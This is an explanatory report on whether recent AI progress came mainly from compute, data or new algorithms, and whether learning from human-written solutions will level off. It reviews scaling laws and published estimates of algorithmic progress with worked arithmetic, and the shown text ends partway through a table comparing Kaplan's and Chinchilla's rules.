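# What drove recent AI progress (compute, data or new algorithms), and whether learning from past human solutions will level off

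## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Since about 2012, most of its advances have come from artificial neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic units that learn their behaviour from examples instead of having engineers write it out by hand. The computation used to train them has grown enormously. According to TIME, the first neural network, the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, had 1,000 artificial neurons and took around 700,000 arithmetic operations to train to tell whether a card had a mark on its left or right side. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, the magazine gives an estimate of 21 septillion (2.1 × 10^25) operations.

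This report examines two claims, one about AI's recent progress and one about its future. The scaling claim is that recent progress came mainly from more computation and more data, with few new algorithms. The plateau claim is that a strategy of reusing solutions people have already found must level off near what people already know, unless knowledge itself expands. If people or machines keep finding new things and writing them down, the limit rises too, and "level off" then means "grow no faster than knowledge does".

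The scaling claim and the plateau claim can each be true without the other. Suppose that recent progress came entirely from more computation and data, and that the data were all human writing. A model might still surpass everyone it learned from by combining pieces of knowledge that no single person held together. The scaling claim would then be true and the plateau claim false. Or suppose that progress came almost entirely from new algorithms, each of which let a model learn more from the same human writing. The scaling claim would then be false, but the plateau claim could still be true, because the new algorithms might only help models reach the same limit sooner.

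AI progress may also slow for reasons unrelated to human knowledge. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, told the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy that past progress came from training larger models with disproportionately more computation, and that demand for computation now outpaces growth in its supply. If he is right, a shortage of chips could slow progress while plenty of human knowledge is left to learn. A slowdown is therefore weak evidence for the plateau claim until someone has ruled out such a shortage.

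### Models, tokens and two ways of learning

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A training run is the process that sets the parameters. The computer feeds the model some text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens, until the text or the budget runs out.

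In imitation learning, developers train a system to reproduce what demonstrators did or wrote. Pretraining, the first and broadest training stage, is a form of imitation in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, described that text to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, taking perhaps thousands of steps towards an answer. A grader scores the answer, and training raises the probability of the steps that earned a good score. In its simple form this is slow, as Sutskever points out, because on a long task the model learns nothing until it has proposed a complete solution. Developers use both kinds of learning in post-training, which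 covers everything after pretraining. The plateau claim depends on the difference between them. Imitation trains a model to match what people have already done, whereas reinforcement learning can reward an answer that nobody has ever written down, provided the model, starting from habits it learned from people, happens to try it.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for "floating point operation", which Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), explains as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Compute in this sense measures work done, whatever the speed of the machine or the size of the bill. It grows when a laboratory buys more chips, when the chips get better, or when the run lasts longer. The supply of chips is itself growing fast. According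 to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in the field.)

Data are the examples a model learns from, which for a language model are the tokens of its training text. The tokens are easy to count, but their quality is hard to measure, and much of the confusion about what drove progress comes from that difficulty.

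An algorithm here means the layout of the network, the rule that adjusts the parameters, and the order and pace of training. "Few new algorithms" can mean either that researchers adopted few of them or that the ones they adopted contributed little. These claims differ, because a field could adopt one new design in ten years and owe half its progress to it. The obvious example is the transformer, the network layout that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that language models then adopted. Sutskever notes that no single experiment in the original work used more than 64 of that year's graphics processors, which he estimates are roughly equivalent to two of today's, so developing the idea took little compute. Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people built on it because it kept working at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. Anyone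 dividing the credit between idea and compute has to decide how to treat an idea that took little compute to develop but much more to prove.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. A common form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting a test text. For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss is the average over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and with 0.1 it would be 2.3. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants, which researchers find by training many models of different sizes and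 fitting the curve to the results.

The term A/N^α is the error that comes from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the error that comes from training it on too little text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the error that remains because text itself is unpredictable. Even the best reader can't be sure how a stranger's next sentence will begin.

How fast the error falls depends on the exponents. If both are 0.3, a round figure for illustration, ten times as many parameters roughly halve the error from size, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and ten times as many tokens roughly halve the error from data. Halving both errors again takes another tenfold increase in parameters and tokens. On this curve, adding parameters or tokens always reduces the error, but each further reduction of the same amount takes a larger increase than the last.

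Size and data together fix the training compute, C, by a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 is about 1,750 times as large.

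The approximation also shows that compute and data are not independent, because training a model of the same size on twice as much text takes twice the compute. TIME also connects the two, noting that more computation lets a system take in more data. Crediting progress to "compute and data" therefore partly counts the same thing twice. The 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in the example could also train a model with 20 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with 5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. These two models and the one in the example would not all have the same loss. A laboratory that learns to pick the best of the three gets a better model from the same compute without inventing anything one would normally call an algorithm.

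Loss measures a model's prediction error during training, and few people outside a laboratory care about it. In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight asks whether it matters, using BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. In one task, the model reads a list of turns and steps and must say whether a walker who followed them would end up back at the start. Loss is hard to plot against scores on such tasks because developers train and test their models on different texts, so their losses are not comparable. E is a lower limit on prediction error for one body of text, which is different from the plateau in the claim that learning from past human solutions will level off. That text includes the results of experiments and the last lines of proofs, and predicting those well can require more ability than copying them down did.

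### Software progress and the units for it

A fitted scaling law describes one way of training. When researchers find a better way, the constants change, and the same compute C gives a lower loss. Software progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, whether it comes from better methods or better data. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which an older method's compute would have to grow to match the newer method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software used.

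Suppose an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain exam score, and a new one needs 2.5 × 10^21. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the laboratory also triples its original compute and runs the new method on 3 × 10^22 FLOP, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount the old method would need to match the result. This is 12 times what the laboratory started with, a factor of 3 from the added compute and a factor of 4 from the new method.

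Suppose that a factor of 2 within that factor of 4 came from removing junk from the training text, and the other factor of 2 came from a better rule for adjusting the parameters. Only the second is algorithmic progress in the strict sense, which is the part of software progress that comes from better methods alone. Many papers nevertheless use "algorithmic progress" for the whole factor of 4. Compute can be estimated fairly well, and these papers attribute whatever improvement it does not explain to algorithms, much as economists use "productivity" for the growth that capital and labour do not explain. That remainder can include cleaner text, a better choice of model size for the budget, and measurement errors.

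This matters for the scaling claim because the claim groups data with compute. A gain from better text would support the claim, or at least not count against it (whether better text is "more data" is debatable). But if the same gain is listed under "algorithmic progress", it looks like evidence against the claim. A large figure for algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it includes.

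A single factor can also mislead because the gain from some innovations depends on the amount of compute, usually growing with it. A method that gives a fourfold gain at 10^22 FLOP might give almost none with much less compute. How to split the credit for these scale-dependent innovations between compute and software is partly a matter of convention.

### Where the scaling claim came from

The scaling claim predates today's AI systems. In Epoch After Hours, Epoch AI's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the second half of the twentieth century, they held that progress depended less on algorithms than on the resources people put into them, mainly computing power and, after that, data. Moravec tried to estimate how much computation the human visual cortex performs. Erdil thinks they were nearly alone in recognizing the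 importance of these resources, but grants that their work was preliminary and, by present standards, not rigorous at all.

The emphasis shifted to data in 2009. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) drew the lesson from speech recognition and machine translation that memorisation is a good policy if one has a lot of training data. Announcing the article on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) urged colleagues to stop acting as if their goal were to write extremely elegant theories. The researchers objected to elegant theories more than to new algorithms. The abstract, which KDnuggets (2009) printed, credits "new algorithms" with turning large amounts of noisy, unlabelled data into good models, so the article does not make the scaling claim in full.

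In *Brains And Other Thinking Machines*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths (2015) divided the credit more evenly. For decades, he wrote, the best systems for speech, images and translation had relied on structure, the best guesses of generations of engineers about how to interpret each kind of data. Neural networks did better because they were flexible, with weak preconceptions and a lot of data to learn from. He attributed their success partly to more data and partly to innovations that let people build larger networks and train them quickly. Those innovations are algorithms, but their whole value lies in making more compute usable, so the contributions of algorithms and compute are again hard to separate. Griffiths also saw plentiful data as the way to free a system from the limits of its engineers' ideas. The plateau claim is the same worry applied to data, that a system will be limited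 by the ideas of the people who produced it.

The best-known statement of the case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective by a large margin, ultimately because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps in the short term, but massively more computation becomes available over slightly more than the length of a typical project. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week. His *A Better Lesson* summed up the argument as the claim that more computation and less built-in knowledge always win, and remarked that it suited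 the thinking of many newcomers to the field. Sutton's lesson is about which methods win, but even general methods have to be invented by someone. The lesson is also about knowledge that engineers build in by hand. Whether it extends to knowledge that a model absorbs from human text is a further question, which Sutton later took up with David Silver.

Around the same time, researchers at OpenAI began to measure the growth in compute and the progress in algorithms. According to 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, they found that companies used about 300,000 times more computation to train the best AI systems than in 2012, and that algorithmic innovations had made systems 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. The compute figure is much larger, but a 25-fold gain is still substantial, and the two figures came from separate papers.

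In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he said the dates were approximate. He says scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, persuaded everyone that combining some compute and some data with a network of a certain size would reliably give results, and that more of each would give better ones. Companies loved this, he says, because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas research might not produce results. He expects pretraining to run out of data, because data is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thinks the field is returning to research, but with big computers.

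On this account, the scaling claim is true of about five years, and progress in those years drew on ideas from the previous eight. The interview led some readers to think Sutskever believed scaling was finished. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

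## How much of the progress came from compute, and how much from algorithms?

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters and training tokens. They can't measure algorithmic progress as directly, so they look for newer models that match older ones with less compute and attribute the saving to software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt for language models, estimates how much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from better pretraining methods and how much from larger models and datasets.

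### From test scores to a halving time

The group collected over 400 language models that researchers had tested on the same three bodies of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one older collection called Penn Treebank. The method needs each model's test score, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, and about 231 models had all four. Models from the same paper tend to share innovations, so the main estimate uses at most three per paper, which removes about 50 more.

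The scores are given as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

The group then took the usual scaling law and let parameters and tokens become more valuable each year. A model published in year Y behaves as if it had N_eff parameters and D_eff training tokens:

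N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods get better at using parameters and data. These effective quantities replace the real ones in the scaling law:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

The formula no longer includes E, the unavoidable error, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. The group found that restoring it made no practical difference. A computer searches for the constants that best reproduce the scores. If two models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, but the one released years later has a lower loss, g and h have to account for the difference.

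Suppose, for simple arithmetic, that the fit gave g = 0.35 and h = 0.69. The effectiveness of a parameter would then double every two years, and that of a token every year. After two years, a parameter would be twice as effective and a token four times as effective. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, these gains multiply, so a given amount of real compute would achieve what took eight times as much two years earlier. That is three doublings in 24 months, which means the compute needed for a given score would halve every eight months.

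The group's estimate was also roughly eight months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by leaving out a model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing score. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across all versions was 7.5 months, which the abstract rounds to "approximately every 8 months".

The uncertainty around that figure differs between the paper's two editions. The March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the version published at NeurIPS later that year gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should normally be narrower than a 95% one, so the estimate became much less certain. Epoch AI attributes the wider range to updated data. The preprint's interval implies that software cut the compute needed by a factor of between 1.8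 and 5.3 a year, while the published interval implies a factor of between 1.5 and 64. Many people still quote the narrower range. The published range is the one to use, although Ho and colleagues are themselves sceptical of its fast end.

They also tried a cruder check that needs no scaling law, measuring how training compute fell over time among models with nearly the same perplexity. For models about as good as Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, the halving time was 11.7 months, and for a better-performing group it was 16.6 months. Both are longer than the headline figure but within the published interval.

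### Dividing the credit

Between 2014 and 2023, a halving every seven and a half months adds up to a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, Ho and colleagues estimate, the physical compute in training runs grew about a millionfold. The two factors multiply:

22,000 × 1,000,000 = 22 billion

So effective compute grew about 22 billion times. To divide the credit for a product, one has to compare logarithms. A factor of 22,000 is 10^4.34 and a million is 10^6, so compute supplied 6 of the 10.34 powers of ten, or 58%, and software supplied the other 42%. (The million is a round number. It rests on budgets doubling roughly every six months, which over exactly nine years gives about 260,000 and a share of 56%.)

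The wide confidence interval makes compute's share very uncertain. If the halving time were 22 months, software would have contributed a factor of only about 30 over the nine years, and compute's share would be 80%. If it were two months, compute's share would be 27%. The preprint's narrower interval would have kept the share between 48% and 72%. The 58% figure is a reasonable central guess, but the published data can't rule out that software contributed more than compute did.

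The group calculated the 22,000-fold saving by extending a yearly rate over nine years. No pair of models in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The calculation also assumes that a method's gain is the same for small and large models, which is doubtful.

Shares of effective compute measure the inputs to progress. One can also divide up the resulting fall in perplexity, but each improvement's share then depends on which one counts first. Shapley values, a technique from cooperative game theory, deal with this by averaging each improvement's share over every possible order.

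Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would lower it to 60, a better algorithm alone to 80, and both together to 30. If compute is added first, it accounts for 40 points of the drop and the algorithm for the remaining 30. If the algorithm is added first, it accounts for 20 points and compute for 50. Averaging the two orders attributes 45 points (64%) to compute and 25 points (36%) to the algorithm.

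Ho and colleagues also divided the progress among four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. One of their comparisons runs from a 2012 recurrent neural network, which reads text one token at a time, to GPT-3. They attribute 50.2% of the improvement to more parameters, 26.0% to more data, 24.4% to better use of data and almost none to better use of parameters. (These figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) Scaling, meaning more parameters and more data, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Across all their comparisons, they attribute 60–95% to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

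This division suits the scaling claim well because it separates compute and data from methods. But the percentages are point estimates without error bars, and the group offers them only as illustrations. "Better use of data" may also include better data, which the method cannot separate from better algorithms.

In these comparisons, the share of progress that comes from algorithms falls over time. It is only about 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. The group fitted separate rates before and after various cut-off years and found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after the transformer arrived. They think the share more likely fell because spending on compute rose sharply, so algorithmic progress continued at about the same rate but made up a smaller part of a much larger total.

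To estimate the value of the transformer by itself, they also let the formula multiply a transformer's error by an extra constant, and found that the design lowers the reducible error by about 5.4%. Because the scaling curve is so flat, an older kind of network would need about 9.6 times the compute to make up the difference (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). On the logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 23% of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

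### Images, exams and the frontier

The method began in image recognition, with an experiment. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-ran well-known image classifiers and counted the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network that had set the record in 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, an update to the 25-fold figure Hernandez gave earlier. Re-running the classifiers avoids any assumption about the shape of the scaling law, but it measures progress at only one level of performance, that of a 2012 system.

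In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a scaling law to over a hundred image models. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Their Shapley analysis attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* puts the central figures at about 45% each for algorithms and compute, and 10% for data. Algorithms therefore accounted for a larger share of progress in image recognition than in language, where funding for very large training runs came later but was much greater.

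Both studies stop before the current generation of AI systems. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, instead of perplexity. It converts each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and models the result with four terms: the logarithm of training compute, the period of release, the developer, and a remainder specific to the model. The period term captures progress shared across the field, and the developer term is the "secret sauce" of the title.

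In these results, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's exam score from 50% to about 69%. With compute and developer held equal, models released in the last of the three periods score 0.69 higher in log-odds than those from the first. That is the same gain as from about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The compute of the best-scoring model, meanwhile, grew roughly 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this growth in compute makes up about 81% of the two factors combined.

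Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. They attribute 77% to compute for the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between those two models, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model-specific remainder fell by 1.3. It fell because GPT-4.5 uses compute less efficiently, compared with OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B does compared with Meta's.

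An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute could also explain part of that fall. OpenAI doesn't publish the compute behind its models, and for large proprietary models Mertens and colleagues rely on estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the compute they assume, compute's contribution would drop from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the gain. When they repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, scaling remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

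The results are quite different away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. Among major developers, the smallest amount of compute that was enough to score 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

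These results are compatible because the frontier is where companies spend the most on compute. A better algorithm can save a developer most of the cost of building last year's model, but if the frontier companies have increased their compute a thousandfold, most of their lead still comes from compute. An input's share of the credit depends on how much it grew as well as how well it works. If compute had stopped growing in 2022, algorithms would have accounted for nearly all later progress, even if they were no better than the ones we have now.

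Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Neil Thompson all worked on the language-model study, and Thompson also worked on the study of 809 models.

### Researchers and experiments

All of these studies count the compute used in finished training runs but leave out the compute researchers used to find better algorithms. A commenter on the forum version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argued that algorithmic progress takes a great deal of trial and error, so any such breakdown gives only a lower bound on the contribution of compute. The commenter predicted that algorithmic progress will stop when compute stops growing. The transformer only partly fits this argument. According to Sutskever, its inventors needed few processors, although others needed many more to show what it could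 do.

The opposite complaint is that the studies leave out the people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, treat AI research as economists treat any industry, as something that combines capital and labour:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is the output of the field, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is general productivity. With these exponents, ten times as much computing power multiplies output by about 1.6, while ten times as many researchers multiplies it by about 6.3. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from US statistics on research and development firms rather than fitting them to the history of AI. These firms spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, and according to economic theory, this fraction equals labour's exponent in a competitive market.

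The formula explains why AI research output grew more slowly than computing power. For decades, computing power doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. With an exponent of 0.2, five doublings of computing power produce one doubling of output, which matches those rates. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that cheaper computing was still the dominant driver of progress, but only because computing power grew so quickly. They find that researchers contribute more per unit than computing power does, and expect that more researchers will be needed as chips improve more slowly.

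How much this adds to the other studies depends on what counts as progress, since papers and patents measure activity as much as results. When Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from thousands of machine-learning benchmarks, it doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than their formula predicts. They suggest that AI's share of the world's computing power was growing, whereas they had assumed it was constant. The exponents also describe research firms in general, and may be quite different for an AI laboratory that spends most of its money on chips. Their work supports the idea that people matter more than studies of training runs suggest, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-3's improvement came from its researchers.

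### How far can the estimates be trusted?

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a basic weakness in inferring algorithmic progress from past models, using the study by Ho and colleagues as an example. The formula in that study treats all models published in the same year as equally advanced. But some laboratories have better methods than others, and a laboratory can decide how much compute to use after seeing how good its methods are.

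Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as another in the same year and has methods that are twice as efficient. Its model does as well as the other laboratory's would with 20 times the compute. An analyst who can't see the difference in methods will credit the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If laboratories with poor methods use more compute to make up for them, the analyst will instead underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate algorithmic progress.

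So if the best laboratories also use the most compute, as suspected, that alone would suggest that algorithms contributed more than estimated. But Whitfill also made a speculative correction using some experimental results, which suggested that progress might be nine times slower than the published rate. Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At that rate, a halving every eight months would become one every six years. Software would then have contributed a factor of about 3 over the nine years in the calculation above, and compute would account for about 93% of the progress. Whitfill considers the evidence for that correction weak. The bias is still hard to dismiss, because no dataset of published models records how good each laboratory's methods were.

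*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that progress between 2020 and 2024 could be measured by how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the 2024 ones, or by how much less compute the 2024 algorithms would need to match the 2020 ones. The two answers can differ, and neither is obviously the right one.

Ho later surveyed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. He says their error bars span about 1.1 to 300 times a year, although the ranges in his appendix run from 1.5 to 400. The survey covers the 2024 study, a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, an analysis by Aaron Scher, and three estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and others that puts many benchmarks on one scale. The table shows each estimate of the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability fell per year.

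| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, alternative regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Ho still thinks "several times per year" is a fair description, because different methods all allow for rapid progress. He also gives an example that needs little statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, the exam MMLU-Pro is based on. Comparing it with other GPT models gives a twofold to fivefold gain per year.

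The highest widely noticed estimate is Scher's, that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 60 each year. He took a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slopes ranged from about 2 times a year at one score to 30,000 at another. Their median was 16 times a year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57, which he rounded to 60.

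A critic replied that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the next models to match them look very efficient. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The objections that remained were that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models often do more computation when they answer, which training compute leaves out. The critic still agreed that 3 times a year was too low. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall and the critic forecast about a 13-fold one.

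Scher measured the speed of catching up, which is different from the speed of progress at the frontier. Once a company has built an expensive model, others can train cheaper ones on its outputs, a technique called distillation. This can sharply cut the compute needed to reach an existing level without helping anyone reach a higher one. The same difference appears in the study of 809 models, where the compute needed for a modest score fell much faster than shared progress alone would suggest. A 60-fold yearly drop in the compute followers need would therefore be poor evidence that algorithms, rather than compute, moved the frontier.

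The largest omission is post-training. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they lacked data on the compute involved. When they included those models, scaling remained the biggest factor at the frontier, but its share fell. Developers publish too little about post-training to establish a trend. Ho's survey lists gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much compute for individual post-training methods, and about 10 times as much for early reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. Leaving out such gains makes algorithms look less important than they were, particularly in the latest models.

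Ho's own guess, which takes post-training into account, is that software now improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If compute doubled every six months, or fourfold a year, it would then account for about 38% of the progress. Its share would be two thirds if software improved 2-fold a year, and about a quarter if software improved 50-fold. All of these figures count better data as software.

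## Do better algorithms pay off only when compute grows?

Ho and colleagues assume in their 22,000-fold estimate that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main method and leaves testing it to future work.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. When they extrapolated to the compute of a large 2023 model, the gain grew to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two innovations whose benefits depend on scale: the Transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Neil Thompson worked on both this study and the 22,000-fold estimate.

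The figure of 3,360 comes from the current version of the paper. It was 6,930 in the November 2025 version and in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. Many commentaries still quote the older number.

### Removing one improvement at a time

The group began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They ran an ablation experiment, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

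No single component made a twofold difference. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from changing how the network rescales the numbers passed between its layers. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a gain of 1.67 times, a better way of encoding word order 1.44 times, and a newer function inside the artificial neurons 1.17 times. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

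The components were worth even less together than these numbers suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", which uses older versions of four components at once and resembles the original design of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They then compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of recurrent network that language researchers commonly used before the Transformer. Multiplying the gains predicts a factor of 21.7, and the measured factor was 7.9. (These measured factors come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so none of them is precise.)

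The group's explanation is that the parts of a model are designed to work together. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did, because its other parts were built for a different engine. Comparing the modern car's performance with each engine would therefore overstate how much better the modern engine is. Studies that add up the benefits of separate inventions can overestimate algorithmic progress in the same way.

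Some improvements were too hard to test on tiny models, so the group took estimates from other research. These were about 3 times for better datasets, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Multiplying these together, and by 7.9, gives about 76, far below 22,000.

### How a steeper curve makes the gain grow

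The missing gains could come from methods that change the slope of the scaling curve. Suppose an old method's reducible loss (the loss above the unavoidable minimum) is aC^(−p) at training compute C, and a new method's is bC^(−q). If q is larger than p, the new method's loss falls faster as compute grows.

To find the compute-equivalent gain, let the old method use compute C and ask how much compute, C′, the new method needs to match it:

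aC^(−p) = b(C′)^(−q)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q)

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the curves have the same slope, p/q is 1, so the last factor equals 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If p/q is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2. A 100,000-fold rise in compute then multiplies the gain by 10 (100,000^0.2 = 10), even if nobody improves the new method.

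Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, a difference that matters a great deal over a large range of compute. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM.

In the experiments, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute of models from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times.

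The smaller improvements since 2017 barely changed the slope. The exponent was 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. On the fitted curves, the gain from these improvements would nearly double between the scale of the experiments and that of a large 2023 model.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for choosing a model's size. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Later research traced Kaplan's error partly to his use of small models and how he counted parameters.

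Take a budget of 10^23 FLOP. Under Kaplan's rule, as Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct it, a developer would train a model of about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. With the constants they use for Chinchilla's scaling law, the best choice is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Putting both choices into that law gives:

| | Error from size | Error from data | Reducible loss |
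|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

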